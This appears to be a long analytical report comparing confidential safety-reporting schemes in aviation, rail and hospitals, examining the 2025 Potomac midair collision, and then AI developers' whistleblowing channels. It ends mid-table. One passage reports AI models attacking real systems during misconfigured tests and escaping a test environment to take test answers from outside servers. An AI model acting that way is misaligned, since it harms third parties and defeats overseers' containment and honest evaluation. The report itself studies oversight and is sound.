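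CIRAS received 250 reports between April 2019 and April 2020, according to its *Here's what people told us about in 2019/2020*. The largest group concerned health and wellbeing, even before Covid-19, and equipment came second. In 2023-24, about a third of concerns stemmed from the condition of infrastructure or the reliability of equipment. CIRAS was somewhat puzzled that staff were reporting faulty assets to it, since the industry has established processes for reporting faults.

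According to CIRAS, the most common reason people gave for using the service in 2023-24 was dissatisfaction with the internal response, followed by their perception of internal channels. People who are dissatisfied with a response have normally asked for one, so the largest group of users had probably raised the matter with their employer first and then used CIRAS as a kind of appeal. The next largest group probably had a low opinion of the internal channels to begin with.

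An outside channel tells a company about new risks only when the worker has not already reported them internally. If a worker reports a broken signal lamp and nobody repairs it, the company already knows about the lamp. A later report to CIRAS adds pressure to act, and may reach someone more senior than the supervisor who ignored the first one. CHIRP's two reasons for going outside make the same distinction, since some reporters are afraid to raise a problem internally and others have raised it without getting it resolved.

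Outsiders cannot easily judge how often the appeal succeeds, because CIRAS shows its annual figures on the actions that followed reports only to people who log in.

### REPCON: reporting to the accident investigator

Australia's accident investigator, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), runs REPCON, a scheme that anyone may use to report unsafe rosters, poor operating procedures or bypassed safety instructions in transport. An accident investigator already has specialists and a public reputation for finding causes without assigning blame, and it does not issue or suspend licences.

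The ATSB's scheme also has a firmer legal basis than a charity's promise. The Australian Government's *Transport Safety Investigation (Voluntary and Confidential Reporting Scheme) Regulation 2012* (2012) restricts what the ATSB may disclose and how others may use a report in disciplinary action or administrative decisions. It also lets a person or organisation named in a report comment on it, which gives an accused company a chance to correct a mistaken report. NASA's alert messages leave such corrections to whoever receives them.

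The ATSB published 79 REPCON reports in 2025 (Sexton, 2026, *Marine incidents prominent in ATSB year-in-review*). The ATSB assesses each concern and consults the parties before publishing a summary, so it publishes fewer reports than it receives. Australian train drivers seem to use REPCON much as British rail workers use CIRAS. Their union, AFULE, reminded members of the scheme after hearing complaints that employers were not acting on the hazards members reported, but still urged them to report to their employer as well.

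### Schemes that the employer signs

CHIRP, CIRAS and REPCON protect workers mainly by hiding their names. In other schemes, those who could punish workers agree not to. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, an American airline, the union and the FAA jointly run a reporting scheme for the airline's staff. A committee with a member from each reviews the reports and decides by consensus whether to accept them. Staff whose reports it accepts avoid the usual penalties. These programmes supply many of the reports that airlines forward to NASA.

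Small operators can share a programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body, runs one for charter companies that took 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. The foundation sees a decline in reports as an encouraging sign of safer flying, but it is also watching for "reporting fatigue". Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* acknowledged that lower participation might explain part of the fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. CHIRP also has to judge whether fewer reports mean safer flying or less reporting.

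The European Union put similar promises into law. Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report listed kinds of occurrence, normally within 72 hours, and requires companies and national authorities to run voluntary systems for everything else. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and states must generally refrain from prosecuting inadvertent breaches that they learn about only from a report. This protection does not depend on the employer's agreement. But the report normally goes to the employer or the authority, so staff have to rely on the law to protect them, whereas people who report to CHIRP can rely on it to keep their identity secret.

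The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007. ("Close call" is the railways' term for a near miss.) A train driver or conductor reports to NASA, which removes the name and passes the report to a peer review team of managers, workers' representatives and an FRA inspector. The team works out what went wrong and recommends a remedy. The railway and the FRA agree in writing not to punish the reporter, so C3RS, unlike ASRS, binds the employer.

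The protection has limits like those in aviation. It excludes events in which someone was hurt, hazardous material escaped or the worker wilfully broke the law, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. It also excludes anything that a manager or Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) inspector saw as it happened. A reporter loses the protection if the peer review team discovers such a fact after NASA has accepted the report, so a worker cannot be entirely certain of protection when posting it. The FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), a rule published in April, describes such losses as unusual and requires every member of the team to agree.

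The same rule bars railways from revoking a driver's or conductor's certificate over a close call properly reported to C3RS. Before that, each railway needed a waiver from the certification rules, though the FRA had never refused one. Unions supported the change but objected that it lets the FRA and a railway set up a scheme without a union's signature. The FRA agreed that unions make workers trust C3RS more, but pointed out that some small railways without unions run it successfully.

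The Patient Safety Reporting System, which NASA built with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for its hospitals, is closest to ASRS in form. As with ASRS, NASA mails the identification strip back to the reporter. Unlike ASRS, it accepts reports of unexpected deaths and serious injuries, which in aviation would count as accidents and cause the reporter to lose protection.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | From whom the name is kept | Who promises what | Events or concerns |
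|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (US aviation) | NASA | Employer and regulator | The regulator will not use the report, and waives many penalties | Both |
| CHIRP (UK aviation, world shipping) | A charity | Employer, colleagues and regulator | The charity will keep the name secret | Both, mostly concerns |
| CIRAS (UK rail) | A service with member companies | The company that gets the concern | The service will keep the name secret | Both, mostly concerns |
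| REPCON (Australian transport) | The accident investigator | The organisation named in the report | The law limits disclosure and use in discipline | Both |
| Aviation Safety Action Programs (US) | A joint committee of airline, union and regulator | People outside the programme | Airline and regulator will forgo the usual penalties for accepted reports | Both, mostly events |
| Regulation 376/2014 (EU aviation) | Employer or national authority | Most colleagues | The law forbids reprisals and many prosecutions | Both |
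| C3RS (US rail) | NASA, then a peer review team | Employer and regulator | Employer and regulator will not punish an eligible reporter | Both, mostly events |
| Patient Safety Reporting System (US hospitals) | NASA | The hospital | NASA will keep the name secret | Both |

Any two of these schemes differ in more than one feature, and they serve workforces of very different sizes, so a higher number of reports does not prove a better design. Two cases where an outside recipient of reports had problems are more instructive.

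### Why the large freight railways stayed out

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic chemicals. The next month the six largest American freight railways all promised to join C3RS. More than 25 other railways, including Amtrak, have adopted it, according to Trains' *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, an opinion piece that favours the scheme. Two and a half years after the derailment, none of the six had fully joined, though Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started partial trials.

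The railways told the FRA that C3RS was slow, worked less well than their own internal programmes, and would let "repeat offenders" escape discipline. The third complaint seems to have been the real obstacle. BLET, the train drivers' union, reported in 2023 that a dispute over whether railways could still discipline some reporters was holding up the promise. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific had joined C3RS early on and then withdrawn over the same issue. An FRA working group tried for two years to settle the dispute, but in March 2025 the agency disbanded it, telling members that the group had "reached an impasse".

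Langhorne Bond raised much the same objection to the aviation waiver in 1979. The FAA could narrow that waiver by itself because it imposed the penalties. On the railways, employers impose most of the penalties and joining is voluntary, so each company can reject a waiver by declining to join.

The objection that internal programmes work just as well is harder to dismiss, because the railways know what those programmes produce and outsiders do not. In 2022, participating railways did tell the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that C3RS had revealed safety issues they had not known about. But these railways liked C3RS enough to stay in it, and CBS News reports that all six large railways declined interviews for its article.

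Workers may not report even after their railway joins a scheme. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) followed one large freight railway's trial among drivers and conductors at three terminals. The number of reports varied between terminals, and many had too little detail for the review teams to analyse easily. Team members thought that workers doubted both the confidentiality and the protection from discipline. The trial was due to last only 12 months, and workers had some reason to expect it to end then, because the railway had previously dropped other safety initiatives after a year. The railway has since extended the trial to about 18 months. Organisers introduced the scheme over two days in the rooms where crews report for work, so anyone off duty missed it.

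The evaluators interviewed the review teams, safety managers and FRA inspectors but not the wider workforce, so the account of workers' distrust is second-hand. It also covers the first nine months, when any new scheme would face suspicion. The original C3RS demonstration ran for more than five years, partly to give trust time to grow.

The trial also had the same weakness that kept United's 1974 report from reaching pilots at other airlines. Each terminal had its own review team. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a hazard, corrected it locally and did not suggest changing it elsewhere. When the evaluators asked, the team's members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem. Sending every report to a NASA office does not solve this if each team that decides on remedies sees only its own site.

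An agreement can also lapse after it is signed. Amtrak's unions temporarily left C3RS during a bitter contract negotiation, after the company introduced a zero-tolerance policy on rule violations. CHIRP does not depend on agreements with airlines, so an airline in dispute with its pilots cannot close it. However, CHIRP has noticed that its reporters tend to hold back during pay talks.

### Why so few hospital staff knew about NASA

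The VA launched a patient safety programme in 1999 with two ways to report. Staff could report internally through their hospital's patient safety manager, or they could report to NASA. The VA called the NASA route a "safety valve" for reports that staff would not make elsewhere. *Confidential Reporting Systems*, from the VA National Center for Patient Safety, gives an undated count of more than 427,900 safety reports in the internal system.

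For GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), auditors interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four hospitals. Three-quarters understood what a close call was, but only 51 per cent had heard that they could report confidentially to NASA. The interviewers explained the scheme to anyone who did not know it and counted them as familiar if they then recognised it, so the figure overstates how many knew of it unprompted. The VA had recommended three of the four hospitals as well managed, so awareness may well have been lower elsewhere, though the sample is too small to be sure.

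These figures measure awareness rather than use, but staff cannot use a channel they have never heard of. At the hospital whose staff knew least about the programme, the quality manager did not realise that reporting close calls was mandatory, and in the programme's fifth year staff were not reporting them at all. An outside channel would have been most useful there, because the internal one had failed, but the auditors' measure of familiarity, on which this hospital scored lowest, included whether staff knew of NASA's scheme.

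The internal system could work very well where managers backed it. One hospital had received few close-call reports in six months. After its leaders told staff that patient safety was a priority and introduced small rewards, it received 240 in the next six months. An intensive care nurse reported that she had reached into a drawer for liquid Tylenol, a mild painkiller, and found potassium chloride concentrate, which can kill, in similar packaging. The hospital gave her a cafeteria voucher and her unit a plate of cookies, and put up a poster warning colleagues. She told the auditors that she had reported because she was a professional, and wondered whether anyone had told the other hospitals.

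NASA could offer her little by comparison. It promised secrecy, which she did not need, and a bulletin to other hospitals if its analysts judged the hazard serious, which she might have liked. The waiver gives pilots a personal reason to learn about ASRS and to tell each other about it.

### Features that recur

Some of the busiest schemes, including Aviation Safety Action Programs and the veterans' internal system, operate inside the employer, and most ASRS reports now start there too. In these schemes, the people who could punish a reporter have usually promised in advance not to, in terms specific enough for a worker to know when the promise applies. Without such a promise, the recipient must keep the reporter's name from everyone who could retaliate, as CHIRP and CIRAS do.

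Recipients also want to know who wrote each report. NASA asked hospital staff for their names so that its analysts could call them, and CHIRP has rejected incomplete reports when it could not reach the author. The freight railway's review teams received reports with little detail and could use them only because team members knew the terminal well.

Reporters also want their reports acted on. British rail workers go to CIRAS because their employer's answer did not satisfy them, and Australian drivers made similar complaints to their union. Schemes that handle such complaints send them to someone who can change the roster or repair the equipment, and ask for a reply.

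A scheme that binds the employer, such as C3RS, protects workers better, but only at companies that sign, and the companies with the most workers may refuse, as the six largest freight railways did. CHIRP doesn't need an airline's consent, so workers at even the most hostile company can use it, but they have little protection beyond the charity keeping their identity confidential.

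## Whether confidential reporting has made flying safer

People who call a reporting scheme effective may mean any of four things:

1. Staff use it, and report a good share of the events they see.
2. The reports reveal hazards that the people able to fix them did not know about.
3. Somebody acts on the reports and removes the hazard.
4. Accidents become rarer as a result.

A scheme can succeed at the top of this list and fail further down. Staff may repeatedly report a hazard to people who already know about it, or report a new one to someone who does nothing. The evidence also gets weaker down the list, because NASA can count the reports it receives but nobody knows how many crashes, if any, they prevented.

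### What a count of reports shows

Aviation staff use these schemes. ASRS receives over 100,000 reports a year, and according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*, 262 operators have 767 Aviation Safety Action Programs, which airlines, unions and the regulator run jointly. The programs cover mechanics, dispatchers and ramp workers as well as crews.

The count does not show how many events go unreported. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the chance that somebody reports each one, and NASA sees only the result of the multiplication. Suppose it receives 100 reports of misheard clearances one year and 150 the next. Any of these histories would produce those figures:

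| | Misheard clearances | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if flying became more dangerous | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| Second year, if pilots became more candid | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| Second year, if flying became safer and pilots much more candid | 750 | 20% | 150 |

In the last row, reports rise by half while the hazard shrinks by a quarter. For the same reason, the charter industry is unsure whether its reports are falling because flying is safer or because people have grown tired of reporting.

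ASRS reports are self-selected, because the people who submit them decide which events enter the data. The FAA warns that some people have never heard of ASRS, that some groups have more reason to report than others, and that people report what seems serious to them. It therefore advises that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

The warning about distributions matters as much as the one about trends, because pilots may report a larger share of some errors than of others. If they report one in five of their misheard clearances but only one in twenty of their bad decisions, a thousand of each will produce 200 reports of the first and 50 of the second, making misheard clearances look four times as common. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots, found that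 the frequency of reports did depend on the type of error behind the incident. Opportunities to learn were poorest for incidents caused by pilots' bad decisions.

Surveys give a rough idea of how much pilots leave out of their reports. In *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting*, 33 per cent of 539 European pilots admitted failing to report safety information or under-reporting it, compared with 53 per cent in an earlier Australian survey. More of the European pilots trusted their airlines' just culture, 84 per cent against 57. This is consistent with trust encouraging reporting, and the study's title suggests that the law played a part, but two surveys in different places cannot separate the law's effect from other differences. The under-reporting figures also count any pilot who has ever kept something back, including one who reported nineteen events and skipped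 the twentieth. The share of events that go unreported could therefore be much smaller, or much larger among less candid pilots.

### Hazards that only a report would reveal

The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) uses engine failure during take-off to illustrate the argument for collecting reports of near misses. A modern jet can survive such a failure if the pilot responds correctly and quickly. Most of these flights land safely and never appear in the accident files, but the crews who nearly got it wrong know something that could improve training. For example, a flight recorder can show that a pilot took four seconds to move the controls, but only the pilot can explain the delay.

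The NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, claims that reporting programmes produce safety information "that might not otherwise be obtainable". Langhorne Bond's regional directors told him the opposite in 1979. Both groups had an interest in the answer. To settle the question, somebody would have to check a sample of reports against what each recipient already knew. The railways that told Congress's auditor they had learned of new problems through their scheme have come closest to doing this.

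Whether the information in a report is new also depends on who receives it. United and the FAA had both received warnings about the kind of clearance that misled the crew of Flight 514, but the crew had not. A report that contains nothing new to the regulator can still help a pilot who reads it in a bulletin.

Self-selection does little harm when a single report is enough to identify a hazard. If a chart shows a turn in the wrong direction, one report is enough because anyone can check the chart. Accordingly, the FAA warns about using ASRS reports to infer trends but says they can be very effective for identifying hazards that deserve further analysis. Other hazards consist of an ordinary event that happens too often. Two aircraft that pass within half a mile of each other in sight of both crews may be doing nothing wrong. Whether the arrangement is dangerous depends on how closely aircraft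 pass and how often, and voluntary reports cannot show how often.

### From a report to a repair

The best-documented successes of ASRS are promises to make two small changes, enlarging the painted X at Los Angeles and correcting the holding pattern on the FAA's chart. The evidence in both cases is the recipient's reply to NASA, which shows an intention to fix the problem but not that a crash would otherwise have followed. Both hazards were also easy to fix, because a single owner could verify the fault by looking at it and correct it cheaply, and nobody lost anything by the change. NASA counts the alerts it sends, but that count does not show how many led to a repair, or how well the system handles hazards that several organisations share and that would take money or reduced traffic to remove.

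In the terms of the table above, an ignored report also lowers the chance of the next one. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting works only if people believe that a report will bring a meaningful response. Research on pilots supports him. Common reasons they give for not reporting include disbelief that anything will change, the effort involved, and fear of the consequences. As the number of reports falls, a manager who treats it as a measure of danger will conclude that safety has improved.

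Warnings can go unheeded even between people in the same cockpit. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) used cockpit voice recordings from real accidents to study how crews raised concerns, and concluded that speaking up was not enough. A de-identified report to another agency probably doesn't always fare better.

### Accident rates

The fatal accident rate of US passenger and cargo airlines has fallen significantly since 2001, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Highlights Persistent Risks in Analysis of 2021 Accident Data*. Some observers give reporting much of the credit. Andy Pasztor, who covered aviation for the Wall Street Journal from the mid-1990s, traced the improvement to a group of regulators, executives and union leaders who responded to a series of fatal crashes in that decade. In a passage that Econlib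 quotes, he says they set up voluntary reporting programmes in which airlines shared data and nobody was punished for the mistakes that came to light.

If Pasztor is right, most of the credit belongs to the airlines' own programmes. ASRS had been running for about twenty years when those crashes happened. It may have prevented others, and it may have shown the airlines that pilots would report if someone protected them, but the improvement he describes began when employers took part.

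Even for the airline programmes, it is hard to tell how much reporting has improved safety, because airlines adopted it at about the same time as other measures, such as the routine analysis of flight recorder data. They also pooled the results through the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which combines pilots' reports with recorder and radar data and grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. Comparing accidents before and after reporting began therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes.

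An airline's finances and management matter as well. Stamolampros's *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* relates the accidents and incidents of US airlines to fuel prices, stock market volatility and other economic conditions. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, a study of 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016, found fewer accidents at profitable airlines and at those with qualified directors and stable leadership. A rich and well-run airline can also afford a good reporting office. If airlines with more reports had fewer accidents, good management could explain both.

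Accidents are also too rare for a modest improvement to be detected easily. In its *Safety Report 2021*, IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives a worldwide rate of 1.01 accidents per million flights in 2021, against 1.58 the year before and an average of 1.23 over five years. It cautions that a single accident can skew the figure. If a reporting scheme cut the rate by a tenth, from 1 per million to 0.9, ten million flights would have nine accidents instead of ten, and chance alone often moves a count of ten by three in either direction. To distinguish that improvement from chance at the usual statistical threshold, an analyst would have to compare two periods of about 750 million flights each, and nothing else that affects safety could change between them.

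Studies that compare the number of reports with the number of accidents are also hard to interpret. Reports may rise because pilots are more candid, which should reduce accidents, or because flying is more dangerous, which should increase them. Both can happen at once, and their effects can cancel out in the data. A crash may also prompt people to report. And because ASRS has covered the whole United States since 1976, there is no similar group of American pilots without it to compare with.

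Reporting has probably still prevented some accidents, because airports and regulators do correct faults that pilots have pointed out. But the size of the effect is unknown and cannot be inferred from the fall in accident rates.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, was about to land at Reagan National, the Washington airport that TWA Flight 514 had been bound for in 1974. Half a mile from the airport, it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying along the Potomac, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died.

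The helicopter was on Route 4, which the FAA had charted along the east bank of the river, beneath the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to that runway, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The gap was smaller for a helicopter further out over the water. The helicopter was above the maximum height when it hit the jet. The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart, but three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed it had.

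Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls there for years. The NTSB searched six reporting systems:

| System | Who reports to it | Period searched | Relevant reports | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Programs | Airline pilots | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | The airline, ASIAS |
| The equivalent programme for controllers | Controllers | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 | The FAA's air traffic arm, ASIAS |
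| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | The FAA's air traffic arm, ASIAS |
| Near Midair Collision System | Pilots and controllers | Jan 1987 to Mar 2021 | 30, not all with helicopters | The public, until 2021 |
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army near-miss system | Army staff | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 | The Army |

Several of these reports may describe the same event, so the totals are not a count of close calls. The NTSB said only that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year in the four years before the accident. The ASRS figure is probably too low, because NASA adds only a selected minority of its reports to the public database.

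The ASRS reports were specific. In July 2015 one described a near miss between a helicopter and an aircraft circling to land on runway 33. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot approaching another runway along the river received an alarm about a helicopter about 300 feet below, which the controller had not mentioned. The pilot suggested timing the approaches so that the helicopter would not be underneath when the jet crossed. Other reports described garbled helicopter transmissions, helicopters flying above their permitted height and one controller handling both helicopters and airliners. The NTSB found all of these problems again when it investigated the crash.

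#### What the sensors recorded

Radar data showed a very different scale. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. Most of these encounters were probably unremarkable, because helicopter crews were allowed to keep clear of other traffic by eye. A separate radar analysis, covering 2018 to early 2025, found between five and six encounters a month at 500 feet or less.

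Collision alarms in airliners help show which events pilots chose to report. The alarm has two stages, a warning that another aircraft is near and, if the danger grows, an instruction to climb or descend. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the airport set off 5,328 recorded warnings and 78 instructions in airliners. That is about 1,300 warnings and 20 instructions a year, compared with some 18 reports a year from airline pilots. The reports and the instructions may well concern different events, but the figures are what one would expect if pilots seldom reported an encounter unless it had forced them to act. The pilots need not have been hiding anything, since a crew may have had the helicopter in sight and so had no reason to think of the encounter as a near miss, or may never have noticed it.

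The radar data showed investigators how often the aircraft came close, but they needed reports from pilots and controllers to learn why. The data did not show whether a crew was keeping clear by eye, or that a controller was doing two jobs, or that a helicopter pilot had reported seeing an airliner and then turned towards it.

#### Who held the information

No organisation outside the FAA could see most of this. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or analyse flight data from its helicopters to check on safety, and pilots in the brigade submitted no hazard reports on any subject in the year before the crash. Yet when the FAA analysed a year of radar tracks after the crash, it found that about half of the helicopter flights along that part of Route 4 had gone above the permitted height at least once.

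PSA Airlines read its own pilots' reports and the pooled data, which arrived three to six months late. It had no access to the radar counts and had not identified a heightened risk. The pilots' and controllers' unions sat on committees that reviewed reports one by one, and they had not noticed a pattern either. Airline pilots had filed 16,116 reports about this airport, of which 85, or about one in 190, were on close calls with helicopters.

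ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk, but farther up and down the river. To avoid false alarms near the ground, the collision alarm gives no orders to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so it gave none where the helicopters and jets were closest. About half of the airliners using the airport did not record the milder warnings. The airport had 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so it looked better than average by the usual measure.

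The FAA's air traffic arm had access to nearly all of this information. One of its systems automatically scans radar data and flags risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 encounters near the airport, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked for rule violations and did not normally look up the voluntary reports. FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the warning signs.

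#### The controllers who did notice

Controllers at the airport's tower had already tried to reduce the danger. After a regional jet and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area in May 2013, they formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving Route 4 or removing the stretch beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. The proposals were refused, and members recalled getting little explanation from senior management.

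They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots", places where pilots should take extra care, on the helicopter chart. The NTSB found some evidence that the tower had used safety reports to choose them, and one of the proposed hotspots was where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and the specification for such charts did not allow them. FAA rules required a review of the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington chart.

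On 14 March 2025, just over six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, as the controllers had first suggested more than a decade earlier. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the route's placement, the failure to review available data and the failure to act on recommendations among the probable causes, and the lack of effective data sharing among the contributing factors.

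#### Whether collection or use failed

Defenders of reporting reply that the FAA had the information and failed to use it. In March 2025 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, angrily described the source of the data on the 15,214 encounters as "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* also faults the FAA for not analysing the data enough and not acting on the concerns that controllers and helicopter operators had raised.

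Homendy's figure of 15,214 encounters is weaker support for confidential reporting than it sounds. Airlines join ASIAS voluntarily, but the encounters were counted from radar tracks, which did not depend on pilots reporting anything in confidence. The tower's working group is better evidence for defenders of confidential reporting. Its members used people's reports to identify the right location years in advance, which is what a reporting system can reasonably be expected to make possible.

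The reply also withstands the objection that it relies on hindsight. It is much easier to pull 85 relevant reports out of 16,116 after a crash than before one, when an analyst must choose among every other subject in the file. That is a fair excuse for PSA and the unions, but not for the FAA, because the controllers had already picked out this problem and sent up a specific proposal.

With the Army, though, the problem was collecting reports in the first place. Its helicopters were half of the hazard, but its pilots had filed no reports. When investigators asked about reporting, the pilots gave no reasons for not filing, and the NTSB recommended that the Army survey them to find out why. Nobody treated the lack of reports as a warning, since it looks the same whether the flying is safe or the pilots have given up on reporting.

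Confidentiality also had a drawback. Because the airlines' reports are protected, even the NTSB received only de-identified summaries. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because nobody had to tell them. One operator changed its procedures when it learned of its part in such events.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) identifies a simpler obstacle: the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Early and later estimates of the number of encounters conflicted, and nobody could say whether Reagan National Airport was worse than others. The NTSB has asked the FAA for three measures that don't depend on a pilot's decision to report: an objective definition, a public database of encounters that meet it, and notification of everyone involved while the records still exist.

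## Where staff at AI developers can take a safety concern today

Staff at frontier AI developers can already take a safety concern to a company hotline or to officials in California or the European Union, or ask a non-profit for advice. In August 2026 an industry alliance proposed a scheme modelled on ASRS. The AI industry lacks a single channel that, like ASRS, is independent of both employer and regulator, accepts reports of hazards even when no rule was broken, protects the people who report and publishes lessons for everyone else.

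To compare the channels, suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds an open internet connection in a test environment that should be offline. The developer uses the environment to test AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computer systems with little supervision). No agent has used the connection, and nobody left it open on purpose. The team responsible says it will deal with the problem after the next product launch.

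The engineer's open connection is a near miss, and real mistakes of this kind have already caused harm. On 31 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). One attack spread to a real security company's systems. Ten days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

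### OpenAI's internal channel

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, after a public row over the non-disclosure agreements it had asked staff to sign. In January 2026 it replaced that three-page policy with a 13-page one, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024 to support people who raise concerns at AI companies, judged the new version the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It is therefore the best public guide to how an internal channel would handle the engineer's concern.

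OpenAI separates misconduct from what it calls AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak safeguards and gaps in testing. As with ASRS, the engineer therefore doesn't need to show that anyone broke a rule.

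But OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently. If the engineer reported a colleague for fraud, the company would aim to acknowledge the report within two business days and pass it to a team with no conflict of interest. Investigators would collect documents, interview people and try to determine whether a violation had occurred. The engineer would normally hear back within 30 days.

OpenAI expects staff with a safety concern to start by discussing it with colleagues. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the concern needs more attention, can take it to the Compliance team, which reviews it with specialists. They check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that the decision is in the right hands, or refer it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI says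 this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

The engineer's review might therefore conclude that the team leader knew about the connection and was entitled to postpone the repair. That would settle who was responsible, but it wouldn't explain how competent people left the connection open, which is what a NASA analyst would want to know. OpenAI also treats a breach of its AI policies as misconduct only if it was intentional or illegal. An accidental breach gets the lighter process, although ASRS exists mostly to collect reports of unintentional mistakes.

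OpenAI has a reasonable defence of this design. Judging a safety concern takes technical context that a compliance officer may not have, and people in a research company often disagree. Treating each disagreement as an accusation would probably discourage people from disagreeing aloud. But the design gives people who report a concern fewer assurances. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomed the new deadlines as an answer to its complaint about silence after a report, but in the policy's text those deadlines apply to the misconduct process. Someone who raises a safety concern anonymously can expect only a notice that the review has ended.

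#### Anonymity and reprisals

The company's reporting hotline, the Integrity Line, accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning the reporter's identity. NASA's analysts need a reporter's name to do this, so the hotline is an improvement on the form NASA designed in the 1970s.

The weakness is that the content of a report can identify its author. Perhaps five people know about the open connection, and the specialists whom Compliance consults may work alongside them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before anyone outside sees a report. OpenAI promises to share information only with people who need to know it. In an appendix for the European Union, it also promises not to pass on details that would identify a reporter unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. AIWI found no such consent rule for staff elsewhere.

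OpenAI forbids retaliation, which it defines to include isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An engineer who got a poor review three months after reporting would have to show that the report was the reason, and the company would be judging its own conduct.

A court might not help either. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it expressly creates one, and most American technology companies employ people "at will" and can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That share may be high only because nearly everyone tells a manager first, so it does not show that internal reporting is riskier.

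AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy and judged that the new one significantly or partially addressed eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. Gaps remain, including that staff have no stated way to appeal and that OpenAI does not publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, calls publishing such figures "Level 2 transparency".

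Even if the channel works perfectly, only that company learns from the report. OpenAI could close the engineer's connection the same day, and another developer with the same fault would not find out. United's pilots had a good internal programme in 1974, but it did not help the crew of TWA Flight 514.

### What other developers offer

In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has since done so. The policy covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on managing dangerous capabilities. In late January 2026, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that still had not published a whistleblowing policy. Google has a public code of conduct and told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares the safety practices of AI companies,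 that it also has several internal whistleblowing policies.

The institute sent the companies a detailed questionnaire in 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the section on whistleblowing. The other four gave these answers about what their policies covered at the time:

| Covered by the policy, according to the company | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
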